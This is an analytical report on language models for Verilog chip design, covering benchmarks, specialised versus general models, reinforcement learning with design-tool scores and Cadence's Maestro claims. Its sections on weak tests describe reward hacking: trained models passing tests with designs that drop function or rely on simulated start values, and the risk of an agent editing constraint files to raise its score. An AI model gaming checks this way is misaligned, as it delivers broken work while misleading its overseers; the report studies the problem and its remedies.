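Most studies of specialised models report pass@1, the probability that a single answer from the model passes the test. Researchers usually estimate it from several answers to each problem. Collini and colleagues generated 20. If eight of the 20 pass, pass@1 for that problem is 40%, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Pass@5 is the probability that at least one of five answers passes, which in this example is about 95%. A high pass@5 is useful only if the engineer can identify a passing answer among the five.

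VerilogEval, a benchmark from 2023, is the usual test. Its 156 problems come from HDLBits, a website of Verilog exercises, and range from single logic gates to circuits that step through a sequence of states. A simulator feeds a fixed set of inputs to the model's circuit and to a reference solution, and the answer passes if the outputs match. A second version added tasks in which the model writes a whole module from a specification.

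The exercises are much smaller than a memory controller, and they have been public for years, so a model may have seen solutions during training. A newer benchmark, CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems), includes tasks that involve changing existing code, debugging it and writing testbenches.

Settings can also distort comparisons between models. *Configuration Over Selection* (2026) examined 26 open-weight models and found that settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, could affect RTL scores more than the choice of model. A lead of two or three points therefore means little unless the researchers chose each model's settings carefully.

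### The case for specialisation

The argument for training a specialised model is that public text contains little expert design data, a smaller trained model can match a larger one on narrow work, and the savings repay the cost of training.

The claim about data is well supported. Most commercial hardware designs are trade secrets, as Collini and colleagues pointed out, so public collections of Verilog contain far more student exercises and hobby projects than production chips. Researchers have to work hard to improve this public data. For *LLM4RTL*, Jin and Yan (2026) used several commercial language models to judge, rewrite and recheck a public dataset before training on it.

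However, the shortage no longer seems to hold general-purpose models back on short exercises. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached a pass@1 of about 91% on VerilogEval in Collini and colleagues' study. Developers can also generate examples, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron. The shortage is probably worse for material that companies rarely share, such as the logs of a failed signoff run, a floorplan with the reasons behind it, or a record of which settings fixed a timing problem. Cadence's tools produce these records, but its customers own many of the designs.

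Evidence on whether small trained models can match large ones is mixed. *RTL-Interact* (2026) reports one of the better results in favour. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples from DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model about twenty times as large, then applied reinforcement learning. With both models able to use design tools, the smaller one reached a pass@1 of 48.7% on CVDP, two percentage points ahead of its teacher. An eight-billion-parameter version reached 44.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model's lead is small, but even matching the teacher would be valuable to a company that has to run the model on its own computers.

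The study by Collini and colleagues is less encouraging. It compared 18 models, four of which had extra training on Verilog. The table shows pass@1 for some of the models on the second version of VerilogEval, first with the benchmark's own prompt and then with a structured prompt, which asks for the answer in set fields.

| Model | Type | Standard prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Commercial, general-purpose | 90.7% | 90.8% |
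| Claude Sonnet 4 | Commercial, general-purpose | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Commercial, general-purpose | 56.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Open-weight, general-purpose | 49.4% | 43.5% |
| VeriThoughts-7B | Trained on Verilog | 42.5% | 21.5% |
| VeriThoughts-14B | Trained on Verilog | 38.1% | 13.0% |
| VeriReason-7B | Trained on Verilog | 34.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Open-weight, trained on software | 31.4% | 36.4% |
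| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-weight, general-purpose | 20.7% | 19.2% |

With the standard prompt, VeriThoughts-7B scored twice as high as the general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. It still scored lower than GPT-4.1 nano, a low-cost commercial model, and a general-purpose model with twice as many parameters. On its developers' own benchmark, it scored higher than every open-weight model without Verilog training, but again lower than GPT-4.1 nano. Specialisation made up for a moderate difference in size in some tests, but not for the gap between these small models and commercial ones.

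The drop with the structured prompt matters for agents because an agent's controlling program normally requires output in a fixed layout, so that it can find the command to run. The VeriThoughts models had learned to answer in one format and lost much of their accuracy when the prompt asked for another. VeriReason-7B, whose training included reinforcement learning, handled the change. Collini and colleagues recommended mixing general instructions into the training data to prevent this loss. A company that trains its models inside its own agents, as Cadence says it does, can also match the training format to the one its agents use.

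Much of the benefit that people attribute to a model may come from the agent around it. NVIDIA tested three models in ACE-RTL, an agent that lets a model run tests and correct its mistakes. Across nine kinds of CVDP task, Nemotron 3 Ultra had an average pass rate of 97.1%, Kimi K2.6 95.2% and GLM 5.2 92.1%, so the choice of model made only a few points' difference. In a comparison of the models with and without the agent, GLM 5.2 rose from 44.0% to 94.3%.

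Specialisation made more difference to cost. Nemotron 3 Ultra used an average of 6,629 tokens per round of corrections, while Kimi K2.6 used 22,579, more than three times as many. NVIDIA was testing its own model, and it didn't say how many rounds each model needed, so the ratio for a finished task could differ. Still, in an agent that can check its own work, a specialised model may reduce cost more than it improves answers.

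Whether those savings repay the training depends on what the model replaces. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026) found that, among general-purpose models, GPT-5-Pro cost 26 cents per RTL task, Gemini 3 Pro one cent and Gemini 3 Flash a fifth of a cent. Reasoning made up 90% of GPT-5-Pro's output, yet the model scored slightly below Gemini 3 Flash on the study's quality index. Much of that reasoning was evidently unnecessary, which supports the idea that a model can do RTL work with far fewer tokens. But a customer can also save most of the money by switching to a cheaper general-purpose model.

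Training ACE-RTL's specialised generator took 1.7 million samples and roughly 10,000 hours on A100 processors, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026). At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $20,000 of computing. If the trained model cut the cost of a task by four-fifths, the savings would cover that after about 96,000 tasks that would otherwise have gone to GPT-5-Pro, or 2.5 million that would otherwise have gone to Gemini 3 Pro.

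These tasks are small, and an agent's debugging job can use many times more tokens, so fewer real jobs would be needed. But the computing bill doesn't include the engineers who prepare the data, the simulations for reinforcement learning, or the testing of each new model. A supplier such as Cadence can spread those costs over all its customers. A single chip company would need either a lot of work for the model or another reason to train one, such as a rule against sending designs to an outside service.

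### When a better general-purpose model arrives

General-purpose models improve quickly, and the next one may do chip design better than a model specialised a year earlier. This has already happened to the early Verilog models. RTLCoder attracted attention because it was a small open model that wrote RTL better than GPT-3.5. Its training added 11.4 percentage points to its base model's pass@1 on VerilogEval problems with human-written descriptions, according to figures in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026). That was a large gain when GPT-3.5 scored 26.7% and GPT-4 scored 43.5% on the same problems, but the same gain would have left even GPT-4 far below the 91% that Gemini 3 Flash scores on the later version of VerilogEval.

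ChipCraftBrain, a more direct example, is an agent that uses Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models with no extra training on RTL. It passed at least 88.6% of the problems in each of the four CVDP categories it reported. One of these was completing unfinished RTL code, where ACE-RTL had reached 80.9% with its specialised generator. The two agents also checked and repaired their code differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. But it does show that a team with a good general-purpose model and a well-designed agent could beat a specialised model without paying to train one.

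The usual reply is that the developer can repeat the training on a newer base. A model's parameters go out of date, but the datasets, tests and connections to design tools remain useful. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) lists several projects that applied one method to more than one base. CraftRTL's developers, for instance, used CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2, and RTLCoder has versions based on Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder. Cadence may soon have a new base, since NVIDIA plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027.

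Synopsys is pursuing both routes, as Sanjay Bali of Synopsys described in Design & Reuse's *Making AI Smarter at Engineering*. It is working with OpenAI on GPT-Synopsys, a specialised version of a frontier model, and with NVIDIA to post-train open-weight Nemotron models that customers can run themselves. Synopsys reported that one of the Nemotron models, paired with a Synopsys verification agent, was 11 times as token-efficient as a frontier model and improved the pass rate for UVM coverage by 11%. EconoTimes' *Synopsys Says Nemotron Model Delivered 11X Token Efficiency in Chip Verification* (2026) noted that Synopsys did not identify the frontier model. It is also unclear whether the frontier model was paired with the same agent. If it was not, the agent could account for much of the difference.

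Retraining doesn't guarantee the same gain each time. VeriThoughts-14B had twice as many parameters as VeriThoughts-7B but did worse on both of Collini and colleagues' benchmarks, perhaps because the training set was too small for the larger model. As developers such as NVIDIA put more RTL into their own training, Cadence may also have less to add on public kinds of task. Its advantage would then depend on material that developers of general-purpose models can't easily get, above all the behaviour of Cadence's own tools.

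Each new version also needs testing before a design team can rely on it, and a chip project can last longer than the gap between model generations. A team might reasonably keep an older model until its chip has gone to the factory, because switching models partway through could change how the agents write code and run the tools. Specialised models will therefore often be somewhat behind the newest general-purpose ones. Cadence's agents can use both, so a customer could give a new frontier model the tasks it does better while Cadence retrains Maestro. Cadence has not said how often it will retrain Maestro.

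## Training a model with feedback from design tools

Cadence credits Maestro's gains to a learning environment in which its own design tools score the models' work. According to the copy of the release at Design & Reuse, the environment consists of Cadence's domain knowledge, curated datasets, the Super Agents, the EDA and SDA tools, and "evaluation harnesses", which are normally programs that run a model's output through tests and record the results. Cadence has not named the training algorithm, explained how it calculates the scores or said how many attempts its models made. Several research groups have trained models in a similar way and published the details, including what went wrong.

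### From an attempt to a score

Each round of training begins with a task, such as writing the memory controller's RTL or choosing settings for the next placement run. The model makes an attempt, and design tools evaluate it against objectives (quantities to improve, such as area) and constraints (limits, such as the 1.25-nanosecond clock period). A scoring rule turns the tools' reports into one number, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

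Developers choose the scoring rule, and their choices differ widely. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 to code that matches a reference design in simulation and 0 to all other code. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) adds three scores, with weights of 0.1 for syntax, 1 for correct function and 10 for PPA, which it measures as a ratio to a reference design. Raising the PPA ratio from 1.0 to 1.1 therefore earns as much as getting the function right. This rule strongly rewards savings in area and power, including those that introduce errors the functional tests miss.

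### A worked example with four candidates

Many published projects on Verilog use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. Maestro's algorithm may be different, but GRPO illustrates how scores can change a model. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean(R)) / std(R)

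R<sub>i</sub> is the score of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's scores.

Suppose the model writes four versions of the memory controller. A hypothetical scoring rule gives each version 0 if it fails the functional tests, 0.6 if it passes, and another 0.4 if it also meets its timing and area targets.

| Candidate | What the tools report | Score | Advantage |
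|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads after ten ticks instead of eleven, so a test fails | 0 | −0.94 |
| B | Sends the wrong commands, so most tests fail | 0 | −0.94 |
| C | Passes the tests but misses its timing and area targets | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| D | Passes the tests and meets both targets | 1.0 | 1.41 |

The mean score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.42. A positive advantage makes the tokens in that candidate more likely on similar tasks, and a negative one makes them less likely. The push towards D is three times as strong as the push towards C. The pushes away from A and B are equal, although A is one tick from being correct and B is far from correct. GRPO limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, so the model learns from many small adjustments.

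A candidate's advantage depends on the scores of the rest of its group. C's advantage is positive because two other candidates failed. If the other three had all scored 1.0, C's advantage would have been −1.73, and training would have pushed the model away from the same design. As the model improves, a design therefore needs a higher score to get a positive advantage.

If all four candidates get the same score, each score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Tasks that the model always solves or never solves waste computing time in this way. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained only on groups that contained both correct and incorrect answers.

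GRPO also applies one advantage to every token in an attempt. If D includes an unnecessary register, the update makes both the register and the good code more likely. An agent's attempt may involve fifty tool runs, some of them useless, and a good result makes all of them more likely. These mistaken updates tend to cancel out over many attempts, which is one reason this kind of training needs so many.

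### What the tools can establish

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the correct answer, known independently of the model. Cadence says in its release that its algorithms and solvers evaluate the models' output against "engineering objectives, constraints and ground truth", but it doesn't define "ground truth". The term could mean reference designs that engineers already know to be good. In his post at Design & Reuse, Sanjay Bali of Synopsys uses it more broadly to mean design tools' ability to determine whether a result works. The term fits some tools better than others.

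Simulation shows how a design behaves only in the cases that someone runs. Zhu and colleagues tested each clocked circuit by feeding random inputs to the model's version and the reference version, in 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles, and then repeated the test with random resets. That is thorough for a small exercise. But the memory controller needs a refresh only about every 6,240 cycles, so a 500-cycle sequence starting from reset would end long before the first refresh was due, and a candidate with no refresh logic could pass.

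Zhu and colleagues also checked their testbench by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, insert subtle errors into correct circuits. The testbench caught 65% of the errors, compared with 40% for a testbench written by DeepSeek-V3.

Formal verification covers every possible input, but it proves only the properties that someone has stated. For example, proving that a memory controller never reads too early doesn't show that it ever refreshes the memory. Equivalence checking avoids this problem by comparing the whole behaviour of two designs, but it needs a trusted design to compare against, which a new block doesn't have.

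Some proofs are also bounded, meaning they cover only a set number of steps from the start. *SiliconGym* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an environment for training hardware agents, used bounded checks of 20 steps. One rewritten audio circuit first differed from its reference at step 19, so a slightly shorter check would have missed the difference. For the memory controller, a 20-step check could find the early read but would never reach a refresh.

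Timing analysis needs no test inputs, but its result depends on the constraints the engineer supplies. If the constraints file gives a clock period of 1.5 nanoseconds by mistake, the path that takes 1.31 nanoseconds passes. Engineers also list paths for the analyser to ignore, such as those the circuit never uses in normal operation, and a wrong entry can hide a real violation. An agent allowed to edit this file could raise its score without improving the design.

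PPA figures depend on the tool as well. Zhang and colleagues collected 178 model-written answers that beat their reference designs when measured with two open-source tools, Yosys and OpenSTA, and scored them again with Genus, Cadence's synthesis tool. Only 34 still beat the reference, while 98 matched it and 46 were worse. In one multiplier, the model had replaced a series of shifts and additions with Verilog's multiplication operator. The product of power, area and delay was 26% of the reference's with the open-source tools but 102% with Genus.

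Many of the rewrites made no difference because Genus turned both versions into equally good circuits. This supports Cadence's approach, since a model trained with Genus gets no reward for improvements that Genus would make anyway. The measured benefit is small so far. On 24 designs scored with Genus, training with Cadence's tools improved the average product of power, area and delay by 1.46 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for training with open-source tools. Four of the designs account for the gains, and Zhang and colleagues trained only one model with each set of tools.

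The choice of tools made little difference to functional correctness. A model trained with the open-source simulator Icarus solved 44.08% of the test problems, and one trained with Cadence's Xcelium solved 44.24%. On one problem, however, Xcelium accepted all 20 of a model's answers and Icarus rejected them all because of how it handles the `break` statement.

None of these tools can show that the specification was right. If its author had copied a delay of 12.5 nanoseconds from the data sheet of a faster memory chip, a wait of ten ticks would pass every test and satisfy every property, and training would push the model towards it. The term "ground truth" fairly describes an equivalence proof and reasonably describes a well-tested result on a small block, but it is too strong for the judgement that a design will do what its users need. That judgement still requires people and, in the end,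 a working chip.

### Weak tests that reward wrong designs

A model trained on scores can learn to score well without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because if a wrong design passes the tests and gets a high score, training makes similar designs more likely.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common this can be in hardware. Of 508 model-written designs that had passed simulation and had valid PPA figures, 54 appeared to save more than 5% of the reference design's area, but 31 of those failed stricter checks. Formal tools found a difference in behaviour in 24, five relied on an invalid starting state, and two had the wrong external connections. Of the other 23, only eight were fully proven equivalent, 14 passed the 20-step check, and the check on the last one ran out of time.

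The high failure rate makes sense, because leaving out part of a circuit's function is an easy way to make it smaller. A score that rewards small area therefore favours designs that exploit gaps in the tests. The problem also occurs in ordinary software, where the specifications are often looser. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 training examples for a coding model and found that 19.4% passed their tests even though the code behaved differently from the correct fix.

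The main remedy is to require stronger checks before a design can earn a reward for PPA. In SiliconGym, a smaller area counts only after the design passes checks on its interface, starting state and equivalence to the reference. The environment also freezes each submission and keeps the scoring tests where the agent can't read or change them. Developers can use mutation testing to find gaps in the tests.

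Asking a language model for more tests is less reliable. In the software audit, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to close the gaps failed on the correct solution, so training with them would have penalized correct code. Running each new test on a known correct design is an easy way to catch this mistake. Zhu and colleagues did this with their own testbench and found that it wrongly rejected 0.3% of correct designs, compared with 7.6% for the one DeepSeek-V3 wrote.

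### Scores that trade away something else

A model can also raise its score by worsening something the score doesn't measure. In SiliconGym, a model shrank a counter from 28 bits to 21 and gave it a starting value in the code. The area fell by 10.9%, and the design worked in simulation because a simulator sets the register to that value. In a manufactured chip, a register usually powers up in an unpredictable state unless a reset signal sets it. The score covered area and simulated behaviour but not whether the real circuit would start correctly.

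Once developers know about such a quantity, they can measure it and give a score of zero to any design that falls short. Cadence is well placed to do this because its signoff tools already check for many such problems. Other qualities are harder to score, such as whether another engineer can understand the code and change it a year later. Developers need people to judge these by reviewing samples of the work, especially the highest-scoring attempts.

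Even when the tools measure everything that matters, combining the results into one number can hide a bad trade-off. A common PPA score multiplies three ratios that compare a design's power, area and delay with those of a reference design. A design with half the reference's power, twice its area and the same delay gets the same score as the reference. That design might suit a battery-powered sensor but be useless for a chip with no spare area.

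Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues at Hitachi (2026) describe a related problem in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. They wanted a model to produce a series of designs with different trade-offs for an engineer to choose from. Models trained with an ordinary score often repeated the same circuit, because a copy scored as high as a new design.

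To fix this, Takeshita and colleagues rewarded each design for what it added to the earlier ones. With only power and chip area, each design can be drawn as a rectangle whose sides are its ratings on the two measures. Higher ratings are better, and the reference design is rated 1 on both, so its rectangle is 1 × 1. A design with half the power and twice the chip area has ratings of 2 and 0.5. Half of its 2 × 0.5 rectangle lies outside the reference's, so it gets a reward of 0.5. A copy of the reference adds nothing and gets 0. The full method used delay as a third dimension and added 1 point for passing the functional tests.

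The researchers took the space covered by the best designs from all the models and measured how much of it each model could cover on its own. With ten attempts per problem, training with the new reward raised a three-billion-parameter model's share from 19.1% to 32.4%. Training the same model on a single PPA score lowered its share slightly, to 18.0%. The new reward produced a smaller gain for a seven-billion-parameter model, from 38.4% to 43.2%. The researchers used 78 problems for training with the new reward and 45 for evaluation, all of them small compared with a commercial block.

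### Slow tools and the number of attempts

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored attempts, and design tools can be slow. Simulating a small module is rarely an obstacle. Zhu and colleagues, for example, checked 15 designs a second by running 32 simulations in parallel. Physical design takes far longer. Zhang and colleagues spent almost four hours using commercial tools to put Earlgrey, a complete system-on-chip, through simulation, synthesis and a first rough placement of its cells. That time didn't include routing and signoff, which come later.

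A training run of 200 updates with 256 attempts each needs 51,200 scores. At four hours per score, one machine would take about 23 years. A thousand machines could finish in a little over eight days, but each would need licences for the tools. Cadence has an advantage over a university or a start-up because it doesn't have to buy licences for its own software, though it still has to pay for the computers.

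Developers can save time by running quick checks first. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 106 of 256 answers reached synthesis. They also started checking each answer as soon as the model finished it, instead of waiting for the whole batch, which cut the total time from 115 seconds with an earlier program to 90 seconds.

Time limits are another remedy, but they can distort the scores. When Zhang and colleagues stopped every synthesis run after 10 seconds, nine valid designs lost the PPA part of their reward. Longer limits let eight of them finish, but the ninth ran for 75 seconds and held up the whole batch for about a minute. If developers set the limit too low, the model may learn to avoid designs that are slow to evaluate, whatever their quality.

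Overloaded computers can make scores unreliable as well. Zhang and colleagues ran four identical copies of a 23-line design at the same time. Three passed and one failed, because the simulations had run out of memory. GRPO would have given the failed copy a negative advantage and the others a positive one, for the same code. SiliconGym gives each run its own memory limit and records whether a failure came from the design or from the computer.

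Developers can also replace the tool with a faster model that predicts its results. *VERIRL* (2025) trained a reward model to score the correctness of Verilog code, so the main model's training doesn't have to wait for testbenches. But the predictions can be wrong, and the main model may learn to exploit the errors. Developers can reduce this risk by regularly checking samples with the real tools.

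### Results on hardware code

Three published projects give an idea of the gains. All three used RTLLM, a benchmark of Verilog design problems. Its second version has 50 problems.

| Study | Parameters | Reward | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 1 if the code matches the reference in simulation, otherwise 0 | RTLLM v2, pass@1 | 57.2% | 68.0% |
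| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | Same | VerilogEval v2, pass@1 | 65.2% | 68.8% |
| Takeshita and colleagues | 3 billion | 1 plus the design's contribution to the range of trade-offs, or 0 if it fails the tests | Share of the best trade-offs on RTLLM v2 | 19.1% | 32.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | 27 billion | Based on running the code in each task's own checker | RTLLM | 49.6% | 68.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 27 billion | Same | VerilogEval, specification to RTL | 70.1% | 86.3% |

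Zhu and colleagues tested their model, CodeV-R1, after each stage of training, so it shows most clearly what reinforcement learning contributed. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which scored 36.1% on RTLLM v2. Supervised training on 87,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose model, raised this to 57.2%. Reinforcement learning on 3,100 harder problems then raised it to 68.0%. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 64.7%, which a model trained only to imitate it would not normally exceed.

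On VerilogEval, by contrast, imitation added 34 points and reinforcement learning added less than four, and the model still scored below its teacher. Reinforcement learning also used roughly 2,000 of the 2,650 processor-hours. If Maestro's training is similar, its curated datasets may account for more of the improvement than the feedback loop that Cadence emphasises.

Reinforcement learning raised CodeV-R1's pass@1 on RTLLM v2 by 10.8 points but its pass@10 by only 4.6, which suggests that much of the gain came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve occasionally. This added reliability matters less for an agent that can test ten candidates and keep the best one, though the agent would need fewer tokens to find it.

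In *iCoder-27B*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained iCoder, the largest of the three models, to write RTL and programs for graphics processors. Its gains in the table come from all of its training, including supervised examples and a stage in which it learned from its own corrected answers. On RTLLM it scored 68.0%, slightly higher than GPT-5.5 (66.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (64.7%). Both were much larger general-purpose models, and newer ones have since replaced them.

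Developers' own figures can be too favourable. *VeriReason* (2025), which used GRPO with testbench feedback, reported up to 2.8 times as many correct first attempts as its base models. In Collini and colleagues' comparison, the seven-billion-parameter version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means here

Cadence's "recursive self-improvement" is this training repeated, with each round starting from the result of the last. Bali at Synopsys uses the same term for a "continuous design-verify-learn-improve loop", so it seems to be becoming standard in the industry.

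Yang and colleagues distinguish systems by what changes from one round to the next. In the simplest, only the solution improves, such as a chip design. In an example from Bali's post, OpenAI's models rewrote parts of an AMD graphics chip, Synopsys tools checked the changes, and PPA improved by up to 14%. In other systems, the software and instructions around the model improve, as Cadence's "self-improving agent skills" presumably do. In the third kind, which includes Cadence's reinforcement learning, training changes the model's own parameters, so the model keeps what it has learned even when it runs in a different agent.

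Cadence's models learn to design chips. Getting better at floorplanning does not make a model better at building the next version of Maestro. As far as Cadence has said, its engineers still design the training, and the company has not described an AI system that designs its own more capable successor.

The development of iCoder came closer to self-improvement, because Yang and colleagues gave most of the work to an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The agent built the training tasks, chose the experiments and worked out why they failed. When one training method broke down, it redesigned the learning rule. People had set the goal, written the procedures it started from, approved the checkers and limited what it could access. Yang and colleagues do not claim fully closed self-improvement. The agent also built a different model from the one it ran on, and iCoder did not go on to develop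 a successor.

A training loop like Cadence's also tends to slow down unless someone supplies harder problems. As a model improves, it solves more of its training tasks every time and stops learning from them. Zhu and colleagues saw this after about 150 of their 300 training steps, when their program had to generate many more answers to find enough groups with mixed results. Making the search more efficient sped up the later steps by a factor of 1.44, but the supply of useful problems kept shrinking. Cadence could draw harder tasks from its own design work or from customers who agree to share theirs. It has not published how many rounds of training Maestro has been through or how much each one improved it.

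## What the 30% quality and fivefold token figures measure

In its release, reproduced by Design & Reuse, Cadence claims that Maestro delivers up to 30% better "quality of results" than a general-purpose foundation model, with up to five times the token efficiency. Cadence calls these initial results from design workflows, which suggests that agents were doing whole jobs and not just answering single questions. As EconoTimes pointed out on the day of the announcement, Cadence did not specify the tasks, the test method or the comparison model. It may have used more than one model for comparison, because the release's summary refers to "models."

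### What 30% could mean

"Quality of results" normally describes the power, performance and area of a finished layout. But Cadence's agents also write RTL and testbenches, and for that work the natural measure is the share of attempts that pass the tests. The same "30%" could describe any of these hypothetical results:

| Reading of "30%" | General-purpose model | Maestro |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate higher by 30% of its old value | 50% | 65% |
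| Pass rate higher by 30 percentage points | 50% | 80% |
| 30% fewer failures | 90% pass | 93% pass |
| 30% less power at equal speed | 100 milliwatts | 70 milliwatts |
| Product of power, area and delay 30% lower | 1.00 | 0.70, or about 11% less of each |

A rise in success rate from 50% to 80% removes three-fifths of the failures, while a rise from 90% to 93% might go unnoticed on a small project. Cutting power by 30% without losing speed would be a large gain for a block that good engineers had already optimised.

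A 30% gain would be modest if Cadence measured Maestro against designs that nobody had optimised, such as a general-purpose model's first drafts. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) had an agent redesign a circuit for RSA encryption, which cut its logic area by 68% and its energy per operation by 83%. A language model had written the naive starting design, which used a bulky divider that computed its whole answer in one clock cycle. The researchers stress that the gains are relative to that design, not to an expert's.

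### What "up to" leaves out

As with the tenfold productivity claim, "up to" describes only the best result. If Cadence compared the models on 20 tasks, the quality claim would be true even if Maestro did 30% better on one, slightly better on nine and worse on ten. The largest quality gain and the largest token saving may also come from different tasks. Maestro might have produced a better floorplan with as many tokens as its rival, and analyzed a simulation log no better but with a fifth of the tokens. Cadence has not said that any single task showed both gains.

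The best of many results is also partly due to luck. If two equally good models each pass half the time and get 20 attempts per task, the first has about a 21% chance of passing at least 30% more often than the second on any one task. Over ten tasks, there is about a 91% chance of this happening at least once. A maximum therefore means little without the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each.

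### Tokens and money

Fivefold token efficiency presumably means doing the same job with a fifth of the tokens. Cadence has not said whether its count includes failed attempts or the tokens that other models in the same agent use. It also has not said how it treats the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens a model writes (output), though output tokens usually cost several times as much.

The agent can affect the token count as much as the model. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues ran their own agent, ChipArc, and a modified version of ACE-RTL on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. ChipArc sent the model about 45,000 tokens per call over roughly 500 calls, while ACE-RTL sent about 4,000 per call over 800 to 1,100 calls. ChipArc used five to seven times as many input tokens in total, though it also solved more tasks. If Cadence ran Maestro in a carefully tuned Super Agent and the rival model in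 an ordinary coding agent, the Super Agent could account for much of the saving.

The money saved by using a fifth of the tokens depends on the model's share of the cost of a design run. Suppose a run costs $100, of which $10 pays for the model and the rest for tool licences, computers and engineers' time. If the price per token stays the same, a fifth of the tokens costs $2 and the whole run costs $92, a saving of 8%. If the model accounted for half the original cost, the run would cost $60.

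A Cadence blog post describes an internal ChipStack job on a design with 12,500 lines of RTL and a 62-page specification, which took more than 200 model calls and about 10 million tokens. At an assumed average price of $3 per million tokens, the job's tokens would cost $30, and a fivefold reduction would save $24. That is less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time at most chip companies, but the saving would matter more if an agent repeated such jobs every night.

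The price per token may not stay the same. MarketBeat reported in March 2026 that Anirudh Devgan, Cadence's chief executive, expects customers to pay a base subscription plus a charge for token use. The subscription doesn't shrink when an agent uses fewer tokens, and Cadence will set the token price. If a Maestro token cost three times as much as the rival's, the $10 model bill in the example would fall only to $6, and the cost of the whole run to $96.

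Spending more on tokens can lower the total cost. ChipArc's agents record the repairs they have tried in a shared memory, so that agents on other tasks can learn from them. On 33 hard tasks, this memory raised the average model bill from $70.90 to $86.50, because the model had to read the records at every turn. It also cut the number of test runs by 23% and raised the number of repaired designs from 27.7 to 31.0. The token bill per repaired design still went up, but a team whose tests occupy expensive simulators for hours would welcome the exchange.

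### Cost per accepted design

Design teams pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones. A more useful figure is therefore the cost per accepted design:

cost per accepted design = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds half the time needs an average of two attempts per success. The table applies this to the $100 run, assuming the general-purpose model succeeds half the time.

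| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per accepted design |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | $100 | 50% | $200 |
| A fifth of the tokens, same success rate | $92 | 50% | $184 |
| Same tokens, success rate up by 30% of its old value | $100 | 65% | $154 |
| Both improvements | $92 | 65% | $142 |
| A fifth of the tokens, success rate up by 30 points | $92 | 80% | $115 |

Here the better success rate saves $46 on its own, and the fivefold token saving only $16. If the model accounts for half the cost of the run, the token saving is the larger of the two, at $80.

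Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*, measured the same kind of efficiency in hours of agent time. They asked coding agents to write RTL for circuits that run small language models, and in one experiment they varied only the feedback from the tests. When the tests reported only the wrong outputs, 144 of 384 attempts produced an acceptable design. When the tests also identified the first wrong value in the circuit's stored data, 295 did. The agents spent nearly the same total time in both cases, so the agent time per accepted design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

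The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last, which isn't true for tasks beyond a model's ability. ChipArc failed the same three tasks in each of its three full runs on one benchmark, and retrying such tasks would mostly add to a team's bill. An "accepted" result also has to be correct, since a bug that reaches the factory costs far more than any run in the table.

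### Comparison with falling AI prices

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a fivefold fall takes about seven and a half months (12 × ln 5 ÷ ln 13). If Cadence's unnamed comparison model was eight months behind the best-value model on the market, a customer might have saved as much by switching to a newer general-purpose model.

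The trend may not hold for chip design, however. Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Rates differ widely even within one subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. A fivefold fall would take six months at the faster rate and more than 16 months at the slower one. Costs could fall more slowly in chip design, because developers have less data for it and less reason to compete on it.

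Epoch AI's estimate is in dollars, so it reflects both lower token prices and fewer tokens, while Cadence's figure covers only the number of tokens. Cheaper models don't reduce the cost of the simulators and engineers in a design run. Maestro could also benefit from the same trend if Cadence moves it to newer, more efficient base models.

### The two customer statements

The two customer statements in the release do not support the performance figures. Hisato Yoshida of Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, said the company expects "up to 5X overall productivity gains while maintaining design quality". This is a forecast of productivity in physical design with InnoStack, which Socionext is now deploying, and does not concern tokens. The statement also predicts that quality will stay level, not that it will rise by 30%.

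Garima Sharda of Silicon Labs, which makes low-power wireless chips, said the company's engineers already find the causes of failures faster with Verisium Debug, but did not say how much faster. The engineers used Verisium Debug, a Cadence debugging tool that works as part of ChipStack, to verify low-power features before manufacture.

Both companies credit products that Cadence sold before Maestro and describe Maestro's benefits as still to come. Their statements are evidence that they are interested in the models, but not that either has measured an improvement with them.

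### How current models score on public tests

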